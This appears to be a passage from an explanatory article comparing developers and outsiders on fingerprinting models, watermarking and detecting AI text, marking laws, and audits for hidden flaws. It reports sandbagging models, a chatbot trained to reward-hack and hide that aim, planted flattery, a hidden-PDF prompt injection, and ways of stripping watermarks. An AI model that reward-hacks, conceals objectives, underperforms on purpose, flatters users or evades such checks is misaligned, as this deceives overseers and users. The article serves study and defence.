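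The near-tie method wasn't among the ten schemes that Nasery and colleagues attacked, but its designers, Hu and colleagues, tested it against attacks themselves. A filter for strange-looking text let 81% of the prompts through, and nearly all the copies remained detectable when the attacker knew only how the method worked in general. An attacker who also had the prompts could evade detection completely. These results look better than those for the older schemes, but outsiders tend to try harder to break a method than its designers do.

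### Using the order of the training data

Alice doesn't have to plant or search for anything if she kept a record of her training run. She can test Bob's model for traces of her training order, using the method of Kuditipudi and colleagues. She takes n passages from her training data and computes the log-likelihood of each one under Bob's model (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it). She ranks the passages twice, by log-likelihood and by position in her training run. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

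An unrelated model should fit her real order no better than a random reshuffling of it. To find out how often chance alone would produce such a correlation, Alice converts ρ to

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and looks up the result in Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For samples this large, that is practically the normal bell curve.

Suppose Alice finds a correlation of 0.02, which is far too weak to see on a graph. With 10,000 passages, t is about 2.0, and an unrelated model would score that high about 2% of the time, so the evidence is weak. With 100,000 passages, the same correlation gives a t of about 6.3, and the probability falls to about 1 in 8 billion. Because t grows with the square root of the number of passages, Alice can make up for a faint signal by using more of them. To lower the probability to 1 in 100 million, she needs about 3,100 passages if the correlation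 is 0.1, 78,000 if it is 0.02, and 31 million if it is 0.001. Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1 when they tested models against their own training data.

Much of the variation in likelihood arises because some passages are easier to predict than others, regardless of memory. Alice can remove part of this variation by subtracting a reference model's log-likelihoods, using a model she knows is independent of her run. This cut the number of queries by about a factor of ten.

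The results depended heavily on the choice of reference model. When the researchers tested a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights using 20 million tokens, they found no significant result without a reference (p = 0.21). The p-value was 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference, and about 10⁻¹⁹ with a sibling of the tested model, trained on almost the same data in a different order. Pythia includes such pairs, but a company is unlikely to have trained an expensive model twice, so it may have to use a worse reference and more queries.

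Of the 41 fine-tuned models in the main experiment, 29 derived from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. Kuditipudi and colleagues count six exceptions to their very low p-values, although their detailed results show seven above 10⁻⁸. Three of the exceptions gave no convincing signal. These three had become much worse at predicting the original training text, and the researchers conclude that someone who fine-tunes a model can escape detection this way only by degrading it. That may be too harsh, because one of the three is, judging by its name, a model for finance, and it may do that job well even if it has lost much of what Pythia learned from its training text. The six unrelated models they tested as a control all had p-values above 0.1, as expected.

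The test also exposed an apparent labelling mistake. One of the Pythia models, which researchers often use to study training, matched the order of a different dataset from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The signal survives a lot of further training. One OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and a test for the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For another OLMo model, which trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less data.

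It is less clear how well the test would work on a commercial chatbot. The chatbot's size may well help, since larger Pythia models remembered their training order better than smaller ones. But Alice also needs the model's token probabilities, which many services don't reveal. She can estimate them by letting Bob's model continue a passage and checking whether it produces the right next token. On one OLMo model, a single attempt for each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test at GPT-4.1 mini's prices would cost about $180, which is trivial for a company that suspects theft.

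None of the 41 models came from someone trying to defeat the test. The passages are natural text, so a filter for nonsense wouldn't catch them. But Bob might notice a customer who sends hundreds of thousands of unrelated snippets, and he could answer them using a different model. Planted pairs also looked dependable until researchers gave Bob a reason to hide them, so I would not assume this test is safe from a determined evader.

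### Working from text alone

Sometimes Alice has only text, such as posts from a social media account that she suspects of using her model. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two tests for this situation. Unlike a text watermark, the tests don't require her to prepare anything before the text appears.

In the first, Alice counts the short phrases that the posts share with each batch of her training data. If her model wrote them, later batches should tend to have more matches. This test needs a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.3 million, which is about 26,000 posts of 50 tokens each. After the model was trained further, for 43% as many steps as before, even 19 million tokens weren't enough. The method might help Alice estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from her model, but it can't show whether one ordinary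 account uses the model.

The second test needs far less text but far more computing. Alice repeats the last part of her training run several times, with the same data in new random orders. Then she checks whether Bob's text is more probable under her original model than under these near-copies. On toy models with 3 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. The researchers also tried the test on OLMo 2, whose developers had published versions that differ only in the order of their last 50 billion training tokens. For the model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the p-value was above 0.06 in a quarter of the trials. The results are erratic because the researchers had only two near-copies to compare with.

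This second test stopped working on the toy models once Bob had fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as Alice had used in training. It is also expensive. If a training run cost $100 million, repeating the last 1% would cost about $1 million for each near-copy.

### Comparing weights

Kuditipudi and colleagues point to existing statistical tests that use the weights of two models to check whether they are independent, so there is no need to query the models. These tests don't work on a chatbot whose weights Bob keeps private.

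Bob could easily defeat a simple comparison of the weights, because he can change nearly all of them without affecting what the model does. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. Two of its weight matrices, W_v and W_o, act one after the other. Bob can multiply W_v by an invertible matrix C and cancel the effect by multiplying W_o by the inverse of C, much as 2 × 3 and 4 × 1.5 both make 6.

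Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, get around this by comparing products of matrices, which Bob's trick leaves unchanged:

(W_o C⁻¹)(C W_v) = W_o W_v

They do the same with the other pair of attention matrices, and summarise each product by its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning mostly affects the small singular values and leaves the large ones close to their values after the original training. The method compares the large ones layer by layer, and it can align models with different numbers of layers.

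Wang and colleagues tested two versions of their fingerprint on 55 pairs of models, with Llama 2 and Mistral as the originals. On their scale, where 1 means most similar, fine-tuned and merged copies of Llama 2 both scored 0.976. A copy that had lost 70% of its weights and then been trained further scored 0.965. An unrelated Qwen model scored 0 and an unrelated OPT model 0.50. The two versions of the fingerprint reached F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973. F1 combines the share of related pairs a test finds with the share of its matches that are correct, and its maximum is 1. These F1 scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the same 55 pairs. A developer checking a new suspect model would have to set the cut-off beforehand.

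They also tried to evade their own test by training a small Llama model to do its job while moving its singular values as far as possible from the original's. They report that they couldn't move the values much without making the model worse. If this holds for larger models and more inventive attackers, it is a real advantage over secret pairs, which Bob can remove easily. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one experiment on a model with a billion weights.

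### Comparing behaviour

Scholars of old manuscripts work out which copies descend from which by looking for variants that scribes passed on, including mistakes. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) apply this idea to multiple-choice questions. From a pool of 3,000, they pick 40 for which the source model clearly prefers the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, and an unrelated model does not tend to make the same mistake. They then put these questions to the suspect model, with the options in four different orders. In one example, a chatbot derived from Qwen 2.5 agreed with the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen 3 model agreed on 10.

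Stemma takes about four and a half minutes to pick its questions and 38 seconds to check a suspect model. Across 770 pairs of models, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 88% of related ones. These included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models. In a second experiment, which changed how the chatbots ran, for example by giving them a role to play or documents to consult, Stemma caught 94%.

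A false positive rate of 1% is low enough for checking one suspect model but too high for searching through thousands. Suppose Alice screens 10,000 public models, of which 50 derive from hers. She would find about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others, so most of her accusations would be false. With the training-order test, she could set the cut-off at 1 in 100 million and expect practically no false accusations, but she would need many more queries per model. Zhang, Safronov and Martin themselves advise against using Stemma as the only basis for an accusation.

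Other tests based on similar behaviour have failed in ways that a single benchmark wouldn't reveal. Kuditipudi and colleagues examined a test that counts how often two models choose the same next token. Two Pythia models from separate training runs chose the same token 80% of the time, while one of them matched its fine-tuned derivative only 77% of the time. The test would have classed the separate runs as related, with a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. Yet when Zhang and colleagues at Oxford compared Stemma with rival methods using plain prompts throughout, this test was the best at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones. The benchmark may not have contained unrelated pairs as similar as the two Pythia models.

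Results also conflict for the near-tie prompts of Hu and colleagues. In their own experiments, the probability that a related model scored higher than an unrelated one was between 94% and 99%, depending on the base model. In the Oxford retest it was 52%, close to chance. This is probably partly because the Oxford group often prepared the fingerprint with plain prompts and then questioned the suspect through a chat format, which adds text around each question. But even when they used the chat format throughout, the figure was only 62%. The two groups also used different suspect models, and the Oxford group was testing a competitor to its own method. Until this is resolved, I'd be reluctant to rely on high detection rates reported only by a method's inventors.

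Stemma's figures also come from its inventors, who assumed that Bob wasn't trying to evade the test. They acknowledge that he could change how his model answers questions from a well-known public set. They suggest using private questions instead, which would make the test depend on a secret again.

### Which tests only the developer can run

For most of these tests, it matters whether Alice has published her weights.

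| Test | Needed from Alice's side | Needed from Bob's side | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs | The secret pairs | Answers | Only if Alice shares the pairs |
| Near-tie prompts | Weights, to find the prompts | Answers, preferably with probabilities | Yes, if Alice's model is open-weight |
| Training order | Training data and its order | Probabilities, or many answers | Only if Alice publishes her training record |
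| Text alone, by retraining | Training data, a late copy of the model and computing power | A few hundred tokens of text | Only if Alice publishes all of this and they can pay for it |
| Singular values | Weights | Weights | Yes, if both models are open-weight |
| Stemma | The model's scores for each answer option | Answers | Yes, if Alice's model is open-weight |

If Alice's model is open-weight, her edge is the secret pairs and the training record, since outsiders can run the other tests as well as she can. If the model is closed, she alone has the weights, and nearly every test depends on her cooperation. Stemma might be a partial exception, because some services show the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. That list would often include the letters of the answer options, so a customer could perhaps pick suitable questions without Alice's help.

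Comparing singular values looks like the hardest comparison to evade, but Alice needs Bob's weights as well as her own to do it. She most needs it when he keeps his copy on a private server, and then she can't get his weights unless he agrees or a court orders him to share them.

Alice may also have to convince someone else, such as a judge. If she reveals a secret pair, she can't rely on it again. Her training record would still work after disclosure, but developers are often unwilling to publish their training data because of competitors and possible copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a harmless part of the record, such as the order in which the model was trained on Wikipedia articles. An outside expert could then repeat the test on those articles without seeing the rest of the data.

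## Laboratory tests of text watermarks and text detectors

A text watermark in open weights has the same problem as a fingerprint, because other people will alter the model that carries it. Alice can recognise her model's text if Bob runs the model unaltered. The question is how much fine-tuning, merging or compression the watermark can survive.

### Training a mark into the weights

Anyone with a model's weights can run it without the software that adds the green-list watermark. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, addressed this with distillation. They ran one copy of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the teacher, with the watermarking software. They then trained a second, initially identical copy, the student, to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, including the bonus for green tokens. Training adjusted the student's weights 5,000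 times, each time after processing 64 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of about 164 million tokens. Afterwards the student favoured green tokens without the watermarking software.

The trained-in mark was weaker than the original but still easy to detect. An unmarked text would score as high as a typical 200-token text marked by the software about 4 times in 10¹⁸, and as high as a typical text from the student about 7 times in a billion. The student did much worse when each green list depended on the previous two tokens instead of only the last one. One unmarked text in ten would then score as high as a typical text from the student. So the lists that are hardest for outsiders to work out are also hard to train into a model's weights.

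Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on ordinary web text, and the mark faded. They left that problem to others.

### How fast ordinary changes remove it

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tests several watermarks against the changes that people commonly make to open models. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on merged models, and *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) compares a new watermark with older ones. The table shows the share of watermarked texts a detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. Losses are in percentage points, averaged over the whole change.

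| Model and mark | Change | Before | After | Average loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, green list | 500 steps on web text (8 million tokens) | 99% | 74% | 5.0 per 100 steps; 3.1 per million tokens | Gloaguen and colleagues |
| GPT-2, green list | 2,500 steps on web text (41 million tokens) | 99% | 47% | 2.1 per 100 steps; 1.3 per million tokens | Gloaguen and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, green list | About 1,800 steps on German instructions | 99% | 35% | 3.5 per 100 steps | Scharff and colleagues |
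| Llama 3.1 8B, GaussMark (random noise added to some weights) | Equal merge with the unmarked original | 89% | 34% | – | Scharff and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B, green list | Quantization to 4 bits | 99% | 98% | – | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenStamp | Quantization to 4 bits | 99.8% | 100% | – | Bakshi and colleagues |

Fine-tuning weakens the mark fastest at the start. The GPT-2 mark lost 25 points over the first 8 million tokens and 27 more over the next 33 million. The mark in Llama 2, a larger model, did worse. Gloaguen and colleagues report its results only at a laxer false positive rate of 5%, but even so detection dropped from 99% to 35% after 8 million tokens and to 22% after 41 million. Gu and colleagues had used 164 million tokens to train this kind of mark into the same model, so Bob can remove most of it, perhaps without meaning to, with about a twentieth of the text.

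Fine-tuning weakens the mark because it pulls a model's word choices towards those in the new training text, which has no mark. Quantization is designed to keep the model's behaviour the same, so it keeps the mark as well. Pruning, which deletes the least useful weights, is also designed to preserve behaviour, and the green-list mark in Llama 2 remained almost fully detectable after Gloaguen and colleagues removed half the weights.

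Fine-tuning does less harm to detection when it uses LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Detection on Llama 2 was still 76% after 500 steps of LoRA training on web text and 52% after 2,500, again at a false positive rate of 5%. After LoRA training on mathematical text, detection on news articles was 99%.

But that last figure overstates how well the watermark would survive in practice, because someone who trains a model on mathematics will probably use it for mathematics. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the watermarks were much weaker in the model's answers to mathematical questions. Scharff and colleagues saw the same pattern. After fine-tuning on German, the detector caught 35% of the model's English texts but only 14% of its German ones. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it caught 35% of English texts and 21% of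 mathematical answers.

Merging a watermarked model with an unmarked one does similar damage to the watermark. On Llama 2, the detection rate was 98% when the unmarked original made up 10% of the mixture, 50% when it made up half, and 4% when it made up 90%. The detector flagged 5% of unmarked texts, so a 4% detection rate is no better than chance.

Christ and colleagues' mark, which they had proved is hard to remove, held up no better against full fine-tuning. Its detection rate dropped from 98% to 24% after 500 steps. The proof doesn't cover full fine-tuning, so this result doesn't contradict it. A more basic weakness is that the mark depends on biases in the model's last layer. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has these, so Alice has to add them, and Bob can remove the mark by switching them off.

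### Attempts to make the mark last

Developers could spend longer training the watermark into a model. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with about 9 billion tokens. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 63% of texts, compared with 47% for the standard version. They also trained a model from scratch on watermarked probabilities, so that it never learned to write without the watermark. After this model was fine-tuned on mathematics, the detector caught 91% of texts instead of 48%. Training for even longer brought no further gains, and it would be expensive for a large model.

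OpenStamp watermarks a model's text without retraining the model. It changes only the last set of weights, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token. Bakshi and colleagues add an offset to these weights that contains 254 green lists. The internal state determines which lists apply at each point, and the method is designed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A paraphrase therefore keeps more of the mark. After another model paraphrased the texts, the detector still caught 91% of those from Llama 2 and 79% of those from Mistral 7B, at a false positive rate of 1%. Detection rates for the three older marks for open weights were between 55% and 72% on Llama 2.

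To check a text, Alice calculates how probable it is under the marked model and under the original:

score = (1/T) × Σ log [p_marked(token) / p_original(token)]

Here T is the number of tokens. A high score means the text contains more of the tokens the offset favours than it otherwise would. Alice has to keep the original last layer private, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find the offset. She therefore can't use the method for a model she has already released unmarked.

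Having the weights does help here. Bakshi and colleagues used the same method to rescore texts carrying the older marks, without changing the texts. For GaussMark on Llama 2, the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% rose from 74% to 92%. The drawback is that the typical score of an unmarked text under the new test depends on the text's source, unlike a count of green tokens. If Alice sets a threshold using news articles, it may produce a different error rate on student essays.

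The OpenStamp watermark also weakens with further training. It outlasted the other watermarks over 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text, about 60 million tokens, but all of them declined. After shorter training on instructions, the detector caught every news text from Llama 2 but only 70% of its answers to instructions, and only 45% of Mistral's answers. The gap between news texts and answers may come partly from the kind of text rather than the training, since direct answers leave a model less choice of words.

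Scharff and colleagues merge a model during training to help its watermark survive later merging. At each step, they mix the model with the unmarked original in random proportions and adjust the model so that the mixture carries the mark. This made a large difference for two marks other than the green list. In an equal merge with the original Llama 3.1, detection of the standard versions fell from about 90% to 7% and 2%, while detection of the specially trained versions stayed at 88% and 87%.

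They also tested a merge with a practical use, half a German specialist and half a mathematics specialist, both derived from the marked model. The special training raised detection of the green-list mark from 22% to 70% in German, from 8% to 53% in mathematics and from 35% to 47% in English. It did almost nothing to stop another common change, fine-tuning, from removing most of Alice's mark. After fine-tuning on German alone, detection in English was 34% with the special training and 35% without it.

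All these experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, and nearly all the changes were ones an ordinary user might make. Someone who wants to remove the watermark can keep training until it is gone.

### Marks on the developer's own servers

A company that keeps its weights private doesn't have to worry about outsiders fine-tuning its model, so it can leave the watermark in the software. The best-documented example is SynthID-Text, which Google uses for its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

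As in the green-list scheme, a key and the preceding tokens (here four) determine a random score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie. This is one round of a knockout tournament, which generally has 30 rounds, each with its own scores. Drawing every contestant would take about a billion draws per token, so the software uses a shortcut to calculate the result.

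Suppose two words are equally likely. Half the time, both candidates are the same word, and the winner has a score of 1 with probability ½. The other half of the time they are different words, and the winner has a score of 1 unless both have 0, so the probability is ¾. The average after one round is ½ × ½ + ½ × ¾ = 0.625, while text written without the key averages 0.5. For any set of probabilities p, the average is

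½ + ¼ × (1 − Σp²)

When only one word is possible, the sum is 1 and the average stays at 0.5, so there is no watermark. If every choice in a text were between two equally likely words, the average over 200 tokens would be 3.5 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. Averaged over the random scores, each word still appears with its original probability, as in the undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues.

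Google tested the system on live traffic and found no loss of quality in user feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. This is good evidence that a company can mark text at scale without annoying its customers. The experiment doesn't show how well detection works, because nobody in it was trying to pass the text off as their own.

The watermark's weak point is its dependence on the previous four tokens. If Bob replaces a random quarter of the tokens, a position carries the mark only if its own token and the four before it are all unchanged, which happens 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Alice would need about 18 times as much text to be as sure as she would be with the unedited text.

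Google DeepMind released the method as open-source software in October 2024, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. Publishing the method doesn't give away Google's key, and it has let outsiders run tests that they couldn't run on Gemini. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) describes one such test on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion weights. The researchers chose Gemma because Google's own detection service gave only a yes or no, not a score they could measure. They found that paraphrasing or summarising a text could weaken the mark considerably, but they used only five prompts, so the test doesn't show how common the problem is.

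Other companies have since adopted watermarks. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that the system builds on SynthID-Text and acts on "low-stakes" choices between words. *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026) explains that the strength of the watermark may indicate how much of a passage came from Claude. OpenAI followed in October. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI would watermark text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU, while API customers elsewhere could choose to turn the watermark on.

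OpenAI also published detection rates, summarised in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). With a false positive rate of about 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages. Changing a quarter of the words reduced this to 17%.

If a teacher had 1,000 essays of that length, 200 of them copied from ChatGPT with the watermark on, the detector would catch about 160 of the copied essays and wrongly flag 8 of the other 800. If all 200 students first changed a quarter of the words, it would catch 34 and still wrongly flag 8. The detector would work better on longer essays. It can't identify essays written by another company's chatbot if OpenAI doesn't have that company's key.

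Anyone who relies on such a detector also has to trust the company that runs it. *VOW* (2026) proposes a way for outsiders to check that a verdict comes from a key the developer committed to in advance. This guards against a dishonest developer but doesn't stop people from altering text to evade detection. After tests that replaced words with synonyms and tests that used paraphrases by GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, the researchers limit their claims to text that is still relatively intact.

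### Copying a mark without the key

The developer can lose exclusive use of a mark even if nobody steals the key. Gu and colleagues showed this with a second form of distillation, which needs only the marked text. They used a chat version of Llama 2 that ran with the green-list software and refused all the harmful requests in their test. They collected its ordinary answers, removed the refusals and trained another model, Alpaca, on the rest. Alpaca, which had weak safety training, learned the mark.

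The copy answered 71% of the harmful requests. A typical harmful answer carried a mark so strong that only 2 in 1,000 unmarked texts would match it. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would therefore attribute more than half of these answers to the victim. Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark can help show that a machine wrote a text, but that nobody should use it to blame a particular model.

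This attack took much more training to copy watermarks that depend on more of the preceding tokens. Building those watermarks into a model's weights on purpose also took much more training. SynthID-Text uses four preceding tokens, which probably gives it some protection, though Gu and colleagues didn't test it.

### Detecting text that has no mark

Much machine-written text carries no mark, so it matters whether developers can recognise it without one. OpenAI has a poor public record of spotting text from ChatGPT, even though it built the system. In January 2023, the company released a classifier, a model trained to sort texts into human-written and machine-written. By OpenAI's own figures, it labelled 26% of machine-written texts and 9% of human-written ones as likely written by AI. At those rates, the teacher with 1,000 essays would have caught 52 of the 200 copied ones and wrongly accused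 72 other students. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

OpenAI had trained the classifier to recognise text from several companies' models, so this test doesn't clearly show how much inside knowledge helps. A fairer test would use a detector that relies on the source model's own probabilities, such as DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023. DetectGPT makes many small changes to a text and measures how they affect the probability that the suspected source model assigns to it. Models tend to write text that they assign a higher probability than close alternatives, so most changes lower the probability. Changes to human text more often produce a mix of increases and decreases.

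DetectGPT did well when it used probabilities from the model that had written the text. Given a human-written news article and a fake one from a model with 20 billion weights, it picked out the fake 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the best earlier method of this type. It did worse when the probabilities came from a different model. On this evidence, the developer of a closed model has an advantage, since only the developer can get the model's full probabilities.

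Later methods largely removed the need to have the model that wrote the text. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues tried many models as detectors of one another's text and found that small ones often worked best. A model with 125 million weights ranked ChatGPT's text above human text 81% of the time, while one with 6 billion weights did so only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Whether the detector and the writing model were trained on the same data made little difference.

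Binoculars, a detector that Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, uses two closely related open models. It measures how improbable a text is under one model, and divides that by how improbable the other model's predictions are under the first. The division corrects for unusual prompts. An essay about a capybara astronomer contains improbable words whoever writes it, so without the division, a chatbot's version would look human. Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT texts in its main tests at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without access to ChatGPT's weights or probabilities.

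Knowing the model is of limited help in detecting its text because the probability of a text depends on the prompt, which the person checking it usually doesn't have. Chatbots also share many writing habits that set them apart from people, so a detector can learn these habits from any chatbot. Identifying which chatbot wrote a text is harder, and the developer's training record or a watermark may still be useful for that.

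Companies train commercial detectors on large collections of human and machine-written text, which anyone can assemble by using chatbots. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors with an older open-source one. The open-source detector was too inaccurate for serious use. The best detector, from a company called Pangram, almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse on medium-length and long passages, even though Pangram doesn't have the weights of the closed models whose text it recognises.

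A classifier that detects AI text well in one study may do worse elsewhere. Dathathri and colleagues note that such classifiers tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. They also expect human and machine writing to become more alike, which would force companies to keep retraining their detectors. They designed a watermark, so they have an interest in criticizing classifiers, but their argument applies to a developer's classifier as much as to an outsider's.

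Outsiders can sometimes watermark a model's output themselves. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* tests a method for scientific conference organisers who suspect that some reviewers upload papers to a chatbot instead of reading them. The organisers hide an instruction in the PDF, for instance in white text, that tells the chatbot to include a chosen phrase in its review. The researchers tried this on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without help from the companies. The method works only if the outsider controls a document that the user will give to the model, and a reviewer who knows about it can look for the hidden text.

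The developer can detect its model's text in one way that outsiders can't match, by keeping a copy of everything the model writes and searching for close matches. In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this with a database of 15 million texts. They found between 80% and 97% of the paraphrased machine-written texts, with a false positive rate of 1%. A search by meaning can still find the original because a paraphrase that destroys a watermark usually keeps the meaning. As Dathathri and colleagues point out, the company would have to store all its users' conversations, which raises privacy problems. The method would also miss anything written by a copy of the model running elsewhere.

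### What marking laws assume

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that a machine can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. A voluntary code of practice is meant to spell out the details. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine several kinds of marking and offer a free detector.

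These rules fit a company that generates text on its own servers, although OpenAI's figures show that little editing is needed to defeat a mark. They fit open models less well. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other requirements but not from Article 50. A provider can release such a system with a working mark but can't ensure that the mark will survive users' fine-tuning. How much the law requires of that provider depends on what regulators consider feasible.

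California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, leaves out text, which is the hardest case. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer the public a free tool to check for them. The state later moved the starting date from January to August 2026. Google's detector for images and videos is such a tool. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models*, reports that it opened to users worldwide in October 2026 and will also work with Apple's models.

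SB 942 also relies on a provider's ability to control what its licensees do. A provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the marking. The provider can enforce this on its own servers, but a licensee with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model without the mark, and the provider may have to go to court.

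## Experiments that give auditors different levels of access

To find a hidden flaw in a model, a developer can study its weights, training data and chain of thought, while most outsiders can only ask the model questions. Researchers have tested how much this extra access helps by planting flaws in models and asking auditors who don't know what the flaws are to find them.

### A chatbot that tried to please its grader

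In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an experiment of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. It builds on how companies train chatbots. A second network, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's answers roughly as a human rater would, and training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so a chatbot can also score well by exploiting them, which researchers call reward hacking.

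Marks and colleagues trained a chatbot on invented documents about mistakes that reward models make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. It began to exploit the others too, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing its grader and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing how it had been made. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the three teams with inside access found the hidden objective.

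Four teams are too few to rule out luck rather than access as the explanation. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the weights.

The successful teams used odd answers in conversation, the training documents, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. The documents were an unusually good clue because they described the mistakes that the chatbot exploited. Training data is unlikely to contain a written explanation of a flaw that arises by accident. The experiment also didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often auditors would report one that wasn't there.

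### Models that underperform on purpose

False alarms caused much of the difficulty in a later experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide how capable they are by deliberately underperforming on tests. Companies use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how heavily to guard a model, so a model that does this could end up with too few safeguards.

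One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a particular trigger. The other three did not underperform, but the team had given them harmless quirks that might look suspicious, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A second team of three or four people received the weights of all five and had to identify which were underperforming.

After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three honest models and judged one of the two underperforming models fit for use. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and finished with two correct. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

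The auditors could read the models' internal activity, but they made little use of it. They had probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in that activity. On one of the underperforming models, the probes gave the right answer across many tests. But the probes also responded to harmless habits such as double negatives. The auditors had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones, and relied mostly on reading transcripts instead. Taylor and colleagues think trusting the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions.

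Training the models was more useful. Training on one correct worked example from a test restored the full performance of both underperforming models on that test. But this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance doesn't prove that a model was holding back. A developer who only wants an accurate measurement can train every model this way and skip the diagnosis. The auditors ran out of time before trying it on every model and test. Later analysis suggests that with more time they would have caught the second underperformer and cleared one of the honest models, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming.

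The experiment had one team of auditors and ten models, including five easier ones from a practice round, so it was too small to estimate a detection rate. The auditors' opponents had also set out to fool them, which made the task harder and more like inspecting a deceptive developer's model than finding an accidental flaw. A dishonest developer might have even better tools, since the proofs about undetectable backdoors show that some hidden flaws could escape even an inspector who has the weights.

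### Comparing tools on 56 models

Human auditors can't repeat an experiment once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. The agent examined every copy 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

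In every audit the agent could chat with the model, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end the agent made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right.

| Extra tool | Needs access to the network's internals? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
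| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of many replies | No | 51.6% |
| Records of 50 automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing the network's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

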